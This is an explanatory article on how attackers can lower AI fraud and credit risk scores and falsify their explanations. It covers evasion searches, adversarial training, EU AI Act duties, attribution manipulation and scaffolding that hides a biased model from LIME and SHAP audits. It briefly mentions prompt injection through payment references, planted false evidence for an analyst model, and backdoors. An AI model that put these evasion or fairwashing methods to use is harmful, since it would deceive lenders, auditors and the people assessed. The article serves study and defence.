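# Adversarial inputs that mislead AI risk scores and explanations in decision pipelines

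## What do risk scores and explanations do in a decision pipeline, and who can tamper with them?

Banks, security teams, employers and public agencies use AI models to estimate how likely a case is to be harmful and to explain the estimate. The case may be a payment, a log-in, a job application or a claim for sickness benefit. A rule or a person then acts on the result. Some of the people whose cases are assessed would gain from a wrong result, and they often supply part of the models' input or training data.

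A decision pipeline of this kind has four steps. First, the system collects evidence, which includes the details of the case, the history of the account or machine involved, and any accompanying documents or messages. Second, one or more models, called analysis components, turn the evidence into a risk score, an explanation, or both. Third, a rule or a person decides what should happen. Fourth, in enforcement, software or staff carry out the decision, for example by blocking a payment or closing an alert. The same software can handle more than one step. But if the model that reads the evidence can also close the alert, anyone who misleads the model controls the outcome, so some designs put a policy layer (fixed rules in ordinary code that decide which actions are allowed) between the model and enforcement.

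A risk score is an estimate, given as a number or label, of how likely a case is to be harmful, such as a fraud probability of 0.86 or an alert severity of "high". A score changes how a case is treated only when it reaches a threshold, the value set for that change.

An explanation is whatever the system offers as the reason for a score. It is usually either a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for the model's output, or text from a language model. Neither is guaranteed to describe what the scoring model computed. A language model that writes a note about a payment is a second model that processes the evidence separately, so its note can be wrong even when the score is right.

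### A payment as an example

Suppose a bank uses a fraud model to score each payment from 0 to 1, based on the payment's amount, timing and device and the account's history. The bank's software blocks payments that score 0.80 or more, releases those below 0.40, and sends the rest to a human reviewer (all figures are invented). For each payment sent to review, a language model reads the evidence, looks up notes on similar past cases, and writes the case note that the reviewer sees. A language model in this role is called an analyst model.

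The payer chooses the amount, the timing, the device and the reference text, a short message sent with the payment. The payer may be a thief who has taken over a customer's account, so the bank has to treat all four as attacker-writable fields, meaning inputs an outsider can control. The account's history is much harder to change because it comes from the bank's own records.

Suppose the thief tries to send €4,800 at three in the morning from a phone the bank has never seen. The fraud model returns 0.86 and the software blocks the payment. A feature attribution for that score might start from 0.03, the average payment's score, add 0.36 for the unknown phone, 0.32 for the amount and 0.20 for the hour, then subtract 0.05 for the account's long, quiet history, which gives 0.86. Several common attribution methods add contributions this way, though some do so on a transformed scale.

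All three large contributions come from fields that the thief chose. If the thief sends €1,900 at noon instead, the amount's share might fall to 0.12 and the hour's to zero, lowering the score to 0.46. The bank releases payments only below 0.40, so this one goes to a reviewer, who reads a note from a model that has read the thief's reference text. Getting below 0.80 is therefore enough to move the decision from a rule that ignores wording to a reviewer who may be swayed by it.

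The value of a false output therefore depends on who or what uses it. The threshold rule uses only the score. The reviewer sees both the score and the case note, and probably relies more on the note because it is written in sentences. Developers use feature attributions to find faults, and a customer who complains may get a letter based on either kind of explanation. A false case note has no effect on a payment that scores 0.86, but it may decide the outcome for one that scores 0.46.

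### Access and goals

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) traces unintended changes in a model's output to the model, its input data or its training data. Attackers can be grouped the same way, by which of these they can reach. Almost anyone can supply a single input by sending a payment or submitting a form. Fewer can reach the data that a model learns from or retrieves, though this is easier than it sounds because inputs often become training data later. Access to the model's parameters or code normally requires an insider or a compromised supplier.

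Attackers also have different goals. The obvious one is to lower a score. One measure of success is the suppression rate, the share of harmful cases that an attack gets labelled harmless. An attacker may instead want to raise someone else's score, to get a rival's account frozen or to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Falsifying the explanation is a separate goal, as the middle band shows. The last goal is to stop the analysis from finishing.

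The table gives a judgement of which combinations are realistic against the invented bank.

| What the attacker can reach | Lower a score | Raise someone else's score | Falsify the explanation | Stop the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input | Yes: the payer picks amount, timing and device | Sometimes: suspicious payments sent to a victim's account | Yes: the analyst model reads the reference text | Yes: a reference that provokes a refusal or malformed output |
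| Training or retrieved data | Yes, slowly: staged payments that the bank later learns from as legitimate | Yes: false fraud reports against the victim | Yes: text left in past cases that the analyst model looks up | Possible, but a crafted reference is easier |
| The model itself | Insider or supplier only | Insider or supplier only | Insider or supplier only | Insider or supplier only |

If the bank's software keeps the queue moving by releasing payments that have no case note, a payment reference that makes the language model refuse to answer helps a thief as much as a low risk score. A system that fails closed sends the case to review or blocks it when the analysis is missing, refused or malformed. That removes the thief's gain, but a vandal can still use the same trick to hold up honest payments.

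The first row of the table also slightly understates what the attacker can do, since "one input" need not mean one attempt. The thief can see whether a payment went through at once, sat in a queue or bounced, and can change the next one accordingly, which makes the thief an adaptive attacker. The bank can make retrying harder, for example by freezing the account after the first block, but it can hardly hide from a payer whether the money arrived.

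An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. The noon payment of €1,900 is a crude example. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, a payment reference could contain an instruction to describe the transfer as routine.

False evidence is an untrue but plausible statement, in a field an attacker can write to, that misleads a model without instructing it. An example is "Deposit for flat, agreed with branch". A filter that looks for the instructions used in prompt injection will find none in that sentence, and an honest customer might have written it.

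Data poisoning means adding or altering data that a model learns from or retrieves, so that its later outputs are wrong. A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or through direct access to the model. The bank could test a backdoored fraud model on thousands of ordinary payments and see nothing unusual.

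### Why systems give explanations, and what the law requires

Explanations help developers and reviewers, and they also serve a legal purpose. For developers, a feature attribution can reveal that a fraud model has learned something useless, such as treating all payments from one branch as safe because that branch never reported its fraud. Reviewers can check a stated reason against the evidence, but they can do little with a score of 0.46 alone.

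Lenders in the United States have had a duty to explain credit refusals since 1976, when Congress added it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses a consumer's application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to obtain them. Telling the applicant that they fell short of a qualifying score is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the score comes from a complex model, a feature attribution is an obvious source for those reasons, but a lender that relies on a false attribution will give the applicant false reasons.

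The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI systems, gives people a right to an explanation that extends beyond credit decisions. According to the *Article 86* page of the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the Act, as of 27 July 2026, a person subject to a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, except those in critical infrastructure. A ranking of input features would not be enough on its own, because the person is entitled to an explanation of the decision as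 well as the score.

The right to an explanation is meant to let people contest decisions made about them. The European consumer federation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without insight into a decision, people cannot tell whether it was justified, detect errors or discrimination, or challenge it. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides such a right. Data protection law does so for automated decisions, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a case about a credit score.

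Article 15 of the AI Act, as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. Systems that keep learning after release need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article sets no numerical standard for these protections.

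Its list does not include prompt injection, though the general sentence seems broad enough to cover it. False evidence is harder to classify because the bank invites every payer to fill in the reference field. It is debatable whether a payer who lies there is an unauthorised party exploiting a vulnerability or just a customer telling a lie.

As of December 2026, neither article has much practical force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements on them, including Article 15. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices.

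Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states on the proposal behind the amendment, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The adopted law keeps that structure, so for Annex III systems the right should take practical effect on 2 December 2027.

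Even then, under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore run an unchanged credit model for years without meeting either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page also reproduces a provision on cybersecurity, under which a system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

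The payment example seems to fall outside both articles. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treats models that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not models whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if a lender later uses their output in a credit assessment. Its typical example of an exempt system is a tool that detects forged identity papers and income statements. This is odd from a security point of view, since a forgery detector faces deliberate deception every day and Article 15 covers resistance to it. Banks still have general duties to secure their IT systems under other EU law.

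A public agency with much the same pipeline would be covered. The draft classes a system as high-risk if it looks for signs of fraud in sickness benefit applications and flags some of them for a case handler, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal even though a human decides. A model that only summarises medical reports for the handler is exempt, provided that the handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. A chatbot that gives the handler legal answers tailored to the applicant's case is high-risk, and an analyst model that recommends an outcome looks closer to the chatbot than to the summariser.

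## How can an outsider lower a numerical risk score?

Models that score payments or loan applications usually read each case as one row of a table, with numbers such as an amount and categories such as a device type. In an evasion attack, an outsider changes the entries they can control until the score falls below a threshold. Unlike data poisoning, evasion does not change the model.

The attacker wants to bring the score below the threshold with the least effort or expense. Let x be the original record, x′ the altered one, c(x, x′) the effort or expense of the change, s the score and t the threshold. The attacker then minimises c(x, x′) subject to s(x′) < t, where x′ must be a valid record that differs from x only in fields the attacker controls.

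Most research on adversarial examples concerns images, where attackers are usually limited to changes a person would not notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this limit makes little sense for tables. It is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is "noticeable", but it does cost something. They consider both the cost of a change and the attacker's gain, since a thief will spend more to move $2,000 than to move $200.

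### A worked score

Consider a simpler fraud model than the one in the earlier example, with the same thresholds (block at 0.80 or more, release below 0.40) and again with invented numbers. It first computes

z = −3 + 2 × (new payee) + 1.5 × (new device) + 0.5 × (amount in thousands of euros)

where "new payee" and "new device" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a payment of €4,000 from a new device to a new payee, z is −3 + 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 2.5.

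| Payment | z | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000, new device, new payee | 2.5 | 0.92 | Blocked |
| €1,000, new device, new payee | 1.0 | 0.73 | Sent to review |
| €1,000, known device, new payee | −0.5 | 0.38 | Released |
| €4,000, known device, known payee | −1.0 | 0.27 | Released |

Cutting the amount is not enough on its own, because even a €1 payment from a new device to a new payee scores 0.62 and goes to review. The thief might instead use a known device, for example by tricking the customer into installing remote-control software. That lowers z by 1.5, as much as cutting the payment by €3,000, so it is the better option if it costs the thief less than €3,000.

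The last row of the table is the most worrying for the bank. If its software treats a payee as known after a single payment, a thief on a known device can send €1 and then the full €4,000, and each payment scores 0.27. The bank could wait some weeks before treating a payee as known, but this would mean more checks on honest customers.

### Searching for the cheapest change

An attacker can solve the problem by hand with three features, but a model with hundreds of features requires a search. Many searches use the gradient, which gives how fast the output changes with each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every feature by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction helps the attacker. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the record back to within ε of the original. Both methods need the model's parameters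 or a good copy of the model.

Query-only attacks need only the model's outputs. They matter here because many fraud systems use gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, which sum the results of many small decision trees. Their scores change in jumps, so there is no useful gradient for an attacker to follow.

Kireev and colleagues designed a search that only needs to query the model. It tries every allowed change to a single feature, keeps the one that moves the score most in the attacker's favor per dollar, and repeats. They tested it on a dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions, letting the attacker change only the card type, email domain and device type. Averaged over three kinds of model, the search flipped the decision in 45% of correctly classified cases with a budget of $10 per case, and in 68% with no limit. Against a neural network, it succeeded more often and cost the attacker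 less than a version of projected gradient descent (PGD).

This search requires far more access than a thief making payments has. Each attack queries the model for its numerical score thousands of times, but the thief sees only the outcome of a payment and must make a payment to learn it.

A common way to attack a model without access to its gradients is to attack a stand-in. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes training a small neural network to imitate the target's outputs, running projected gradient descent (PGD) against the imitation, and submitting the altered records to the target. This method still needs the target's probabilities, which banks do not normally show to payers. The study also lets every feature change freely, so some of its altered records may be impossible for an applicant to submit.

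An attacker may instead train the stand-in on similar data. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) found that a stand-in trained on a small substitute dataset could be used to evade popular classifiers with high probability. In *FRAUDability* (2023), a study of attacks on fraud detectors, an attacker who held the accounts of 320 users, 5% of the defender's data, stole only about €100 less than one with more data.

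Another obstacle is that payers cannot set the model's features directly. Earlier work reviewed in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that a fraudster controls only the raw transaction. The bank computes the features from it. For example, a thief cannot enter "known payee" on a payment form and has to send the €1 first to make the payee known.

### Why tables are harder to attack than images

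Almost any small change to an image's pixels gives another valid image. In a table, however, the attacker has no control over many features, such as a credit bureau's records, and others must be whole numbers or one of a few categories. An FGSM step with ε = 0.1 on the €4,000 payment lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.89 by changing the amount to €3,900 and making the payee and device each 0.9 new. No such payment can exist, because a payee or device is either new or not.

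Some fields also depend on each other. A loan's monthly instalment is calculated from its amount, interest rate and term, so a lender's software can reject a mismatched record before a model scores it.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that rounds numbers and forces a single category after an attack has altered a record. The tool then gives less weight to attacks that still break the data's rules or stray too far from the original record.

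*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack's success can depend on how it keeps records valid. The experiment targeted a neural network trained on loans from Lending Club, a US online lending platform, with a test set of roughly 26,800 loans. An average of 3.7 successful attacks remained when a gradient attack ran without any rules and invalid records were thrown out afterwards, compared with 2,071 when the instalment was recalculated after every step of the attack.

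They then froze the fields that a borrower cannot change, and the number rose again, to 2,832, even though the attacker had less freedom. This is probably because the attack could no longer break other rules, such as the one that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. The share of valid records rose from 78% to 100%.

On online card payment data, freezing fields had the opposite effect and cut successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the card model relying mostly on features that a payer cannot change, which the loan model did not. A bank that tests its model with attacks and only afterwards discards the invalid ones could therefore conclude that a weak model is safe.

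### Adversarial training for credit models

The simplest defence is to drop every feature that the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% for detecting Twitter bots and from 75.5% to 68.5% for detecting payment fraud. For home loans, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%, so the defence is hardly practical for a lender.

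Adversarial training keeps those features. Developers attack their own model and add the altered records, with the correct labels, to its training data. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested this on 396,030 Lending Club loans that had been either repaid or written off. They let the attacker change four numbers (annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving debt such as card balances, and the share of the revolving credit limit in use) and two categories (the loan's purpose and the postcode).

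Researchers used four attacks. FGSM and PGD could change each number in a record by up to a tenth of its range. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves a record across the model's decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise, which requires no knowledge of the model, sets some numbers to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan as safer than a random written-off one. Guessing gives 0.5. Without an attack, all three models (logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, the type of network behind language models) scored about 0.90. Under attack, they scored between 0.855 and 0.878. The effect on detecting bad loans was larger. Logistic regression caught 76% of the written-off loans before the attack, 65% under FGSM and 56% under DeepFool.

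Adversarial training seemed to do more than cancel the attack, which is the most a defence should do. After training on FGSM examples, the transformer's AUC under FGSM rose from 0.868 to 0.980, well above the 0.905 that the ordinary transformer reached with no attack. FGSM shifts records by a fixed amount, and Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise the shift. In their results, the share of good loans accepted is the same with and without the attack, which suggests that the attack altered only the loans that later failed and that the shift therefore became a sign of a bad loan.

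The retrained transformer caught 94% of the bad loans that FGSM had altered, but only 68% of unaltered bad loans, down from 76% before retraining (it also accepted more good loans). A borrower who knew about this gap would stop making the alteration. The 0.980 figure is therefore evidence of resistance to one fixed attack, but little evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

The same retrained model was less well protected against other attacks. It scored 0.894 under DeepFool, compared with 0.856 for the ordinary transformer, and did slightly worse than the ordinary transformer under salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture of all four attacks gave steadier scores of 0.979 under FGSM, 0.917 under DeepFool and 0.875 under noise, with almost no loss on unaltered loans. Training on DeepFool alone produced smaller gains, but Niewzwaag and colleagues consider them more genuine because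 DeepFool's minimal changes leave no fixed pattern for the model to recognise.

They repeated the experiment on a much smaller dataset from Prosper, another US lending platform, where AUC was only about 0.70 before any attack. The neural network's AUC fell to 0.59 under FGSM and 0.55 under DeepFool, which is close to guessing. Training on FGSM examples raised its AUC under FGSM to 0.81, again higher than with no attack. The results follow the same pattern as on the first dataset, and it is still unclear what that pattern means.

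The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are "stylised approximations" which do not fully capture borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. For example, the debt-to-income ratio depends on income, but the study describes no step that keeps the two consistent. Incomes in the raw data also run up to $8.7 million, with an average of about $74,000, so misstating income by a tenth of the range could far exceed the average income, depending on which outliers the researchers removed.

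Developers also have to guess how much an attacker will spend. Kireev and colleagues found that training against a budget a hundred times too small still left the attacker a high profit. For home loans, training against a fixed budget sometimes raised the profit of an attacker who spent more on valuable cases. Training that protected those cases more worked better and also helped against attackers with a fixed budget.

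### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a newer kind of scoring model that needs no training on the user's own data. It is a transformer that its developers have already trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. The user supplies some labelled records, called the context, along with a new case, and the model predicts the new case's label.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, alongside seven ordinary models. Their data covered loans, phishing web addresses and intensive care patients. The strongest attack combines a gradient attack with a slower evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most promising records. Both stages take account of the rules for valid records.

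The table covers seven of the nine models and shows the percentage of cases in the class of interest that each labelled correctly on the loan data. The defence was adversarial training for the ordinary neural networks (RLN, TabTransformer and STG) and a new method, explained below, for the foundation models.

| Model | No attack | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
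| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 69.9 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 13.4 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | Not reported |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | Not reported |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 41.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 39.6 |

The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost under attack when they had no defense. Adversarial training protected two of the ordinary networks but left STG labelling only 16.7% of cases correctly, even without an attack.

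These results are a worst case, because the attacker had the model and its exact context. TabPFNv2 still labelled 33% of cases correctly when the attacker had only a different sample of loans from the same source, and 46% when the attacker had a tenth of the context. A lender gets some protection by keeping its context secret. Secrecy helped much less on the hospital data, where TabPFNv2's accuracy was 37% when the attacker had a tenth of the context and 31% when the attacker had all of it.

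The new defence changes the context but not the model's parameters. It attacks part of the context, puts the altered records back with their correct labels, and repeats the process on the updated context. This raised TabPFNv2's result on the loan data from 9.0% to 41.2%, whereas retraining the model's parameters on attacked records reached only 12.0%.

As in the lending study, the defence's success depended on the attack used in training. When Djilani and colleagues built the context with the gradient attack alone, TabPFNv2 labelled 94.7% of the phishing cases correctly under that attack. Under the stronger attack, it labelled only 25.9% correctly, almost the same as with no defence.

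### Deception and honest adaptation

These experiments treat any change that improves a score as an attack, but people also change their behaviour honestly. A borrower who learns that heavy card debt counts against an application may pay it down, which makes them a safer borrower. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response "gaming" if it changes the prediction but not the outcome the model is meant to predict, and "improvement" if it changes both.

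A scoring model cannot always distinguish a change that lowers risk from one that lowers only the score, because its only input is the record. Suppose two borrowers each cut their card balance from 80% to 30% of the limit, one using savings and the other using a loan from a lender that does not report to credit bureaus. If their records are otherwise the same, the model will give them the same score, however its developers trained it. The same problem arises with payments, where a customer who uses an old laptop because the bank always queries new phones can produce the same record as a thief controlling that laptop.

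Miller and colleagues give the example of an employer whose model favours software engineers with many contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to raise their scores become better engineers if contributing builds skill, but not if skilled people merely tend to contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same correlation, so more historical data may not show which is right. They prove that designing a model that encourages improvement is as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome.

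*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) works out what a lender should do when applicants' responses can be real improvements. In its model, a score is a weighted sum of features, and each feature has a fixed price per unit of improvement. Applicants who respond change only the feature that raises their score most for the money, and they stop exactly at the threshold. Applicants too far below the threshold change nothing.

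If none of these changes were real, the lender could restore its original decisions by raising the threshold by the largest increase applicants would find worthwhile. If the changes are real, that threshold is too strict, and with a single feature the best one lies between it and the original.

The result depends on the assumption that people whose features change will repay as reliably as people who already had those features. This is plausible for a borrower who has paid down debt, but false for one who has invented a salary. The lender could expose the invented salary by asking for a payslip.

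## How can an explanation be made false while the score stays the same?

An attacker may prefer to falsify the explanation and leave the score unchanged. If a thief's payment is going to a reviewer anyway, the thief gains when the listed reasons look harmless. A lender whose model discriminates gains if an auditor sees reasons unrelated to race or sex. Deception is much easier for the lender, who controls the model, than for the thief, who can change only the input.

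### How feature attribution works

The simplest feature attribution uses the gradient. In the small fraud model from the previous section, the weights were 2 for a new payee, 1.5 for a new device and 0.5 for each thousand euros. The gradient is always in that ratio, so the payee gets 50% of the credit, the device 37.5% and the amount 12.5%. These shares describe how sensitive the score is to a small change in each feature. They are the same for a €1 payment as for a €4,000 one, so a reviewer can't use them to see what raised a given score. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies each feature's result by how much that feature changed.

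LIME needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. LIME makes many altered copies of the record, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to those scores. The weights are the attribution. If f is the model, g the weighted sum and π(x′) a number that is larger for copies x′ close to the original, LIME picks the g that minimises

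Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. With n features, the credit for feature i is

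φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the model's output when it has only those features.

Take a €1,000 payment from a new device to a new payee, keep the amount fixed, and treat "known" as the value of any absent feature. The fraud model then gives four scores:

| Payee | Device | Score |
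|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 0.08 |
| New | Known | 0.38 |
| Known | New | 0.27 |
| New | New | 0.73 |

A new payee adds 0.30 when the device is known and 0.46 when the device is new. With two features, the formula weights each case by one half, so the payee's credit is their average, 0.38. The device's credit is the average of 0.19 and 0.35, or 0.27. Adding both credits to the starting score of 0.08 gives 0.73.

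Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with this property and two others: an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so SHAP usually fills the gaps with values from other records. KernelSHAP, the version that works on any model, treats the features as independent when it does this, so it can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. LIME adds random noise to numbers, which can give a "new device" field a value of 0.4 when only 0 and 1 are possible. Both methods therefore base their explanations partly on how the model treats records that no customer could submit.

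### Changing only the input

Suppose a network outputs the larger of two inputs, 0.50 for the device and 0.49 for the amount. The output is 0.50, and the gradient assigns all the credit to the device because a tiny change in the amount has no effect. If an attacker swaps the two values, the output is still 0.50, but the amount gets all the credit. SHAP values change much less, with the device's credit falling only from 0.255 to 0.245 when zero is the reference.

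Neural networks contain many such switches. A common building block, ReLU, passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the network's output consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves along the surface keeps the output constant, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a summary of the mathematics, known constructions change the attribution by an arbitrarily large amount while the output changes at most in proportion to the size of the alteration to the input.

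The idea goes back to Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They looked for a small alteration δ to an input x that solves this problem:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j and an unchanged predicted label

Here I is the attribution and D measures how far apart two attributions are. The attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that changes the attribution most. It keeps the input whose attribution differs most from the original while the label stays the same. The gradient is constant on a flat piece of the network, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore calculated the steps on a copy of the network with rounded creases, then tested the resulting input on the real network.

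They attacked 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. In one example, the attribution for a picture of a truck moved to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the picture a trailer truck. Random noise with the same limit on each pixel left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000, so these attributions were unstable even without an attacker. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three main methods to attack.

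Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the attribution match a target of their choice. Their attack searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ × ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution, hᵗ the target, g the network's output, and γ the weight given to keeping the output constant. They tested six attribution methods on 100 photographs each, using another photograph's attribution as the target. A picture of a dog, for example, got the attribution of a picture of a cat. No label changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001.

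Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that, when gradients are scaled to the same length, their direction can change by at most the greatest curvature of the surface of equal-score inputs times the distance travelled along it. This suggests defending against manipulation by calculating the explanation from a copy of the network whose creases have been rounded into curves. In their tests, this smoothing recovered the original attributions from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the smoothed explanation directly, though they found this substantially harder. The smoothed copy is also a slightly different network from the one that produced the score.

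Whether these explanations are false is debatable. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct before and after the attack, and that the network is the fragile part. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's output, and they want a measure that exposes weaknesses in the attribution method instead of the network. Knowing whether the method or the network is at fault matters to someone choosing a method, but it helps a reviewer less, because an accurate gradient can still send them to the wrong part of a case.

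*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger defence, with a guarantee for individual pixels. The method turns an attribution into a map that labels each pixel as among the most important or not. It adds random noise to the image many times, recomputes the map each time, and certifies a pixel only if its label is the same in more than a set share τ of the runs. With high confidence, no alteration to the image smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(τ) can then change that pixel's label, where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the limit is 0.10. The method leaves the remaining pixels unlabelled.

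The guarantee works for any attribution method, and Anani and colleagues tested twelve of them on five image classifiers. But it covers only small changes, which excludes switching from a new device to a known one, and it doesn't ensure that a stable attribution is correct.

There is little evidence about this attack on tabular data. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists nine attacks that change only the input: seven on images, one on text, and one on tables of security data. Ghorbani and colleagues' analysis also suggests that the danger grows with the number of input features, and a photograph has many thousands more than a payment. A thief would also usually lack the model's gradients, and could alter only a few fields. Against a bank's fraud model, this attack looks much less practical than lowering the score.

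### Hiding a biased model from an auditor

A model's owner can make an explanation false without altering anyone's record. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes an owner who wants to use a discriminatory model but must first let customers or regulators query it. The owner knows that LIME and SHAP query models with artificial records, and builds the model to treat those records differently from real ones. Researchers call this kind of concealment fairwashing.

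The construction, known as scaffolding, combines a biased model, a harmless model, and a detector that classifies each record as real or artificial. The biased model scores the records classified as real, and the harmless model scores the rest. To train the detector, the owner generates artificial records from real ones in the same way as LIME or SHAP, labels both kinds, and fits an ordinary classifier, in this case a random forest of 100 trees.

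Slack and colleagues used data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities (Communities and Crime) and 1,000 loan applicants (German Credit). The biased model decided by race alone in the first two datasets and by sex alone in the third. The harmless model used one invented feature unrelated to race in the first two, and the loan instalment as a percentage of income in the third.

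The table shows how often the attack made the harmless feature rank first instead of the sensitive one, in the tenth of the records held out for testing. It also shows how often the combined model made the same decision as the biased model.

| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions, LIME attack | Same decisions, SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
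| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

LIME was easier to mislead, and doing so changed none of the biased model's decisions. The SHAP results are less impressive than the third column suggests. On Communities and Crime, the attack misled SHAP every time, but partly by reducing the discrimination it was meant to hide. A quarter of the decisions no longer matched the biased model's, presumably because the detector mistook many real records for artificial ones.

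The attack on SHAP also succeeded less often when the harmless model used two invented features instead of one, removing race from first place in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to local accuracy, the requirement that the credits add up to the difference between the score and the average. They say that when no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credits over several.

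How well the attack works depends on how accurate the detector is. Slack and colleagues varied the detector's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME's explanations kept including race until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP's began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely. An attack built for LIME did not work on SHAP.

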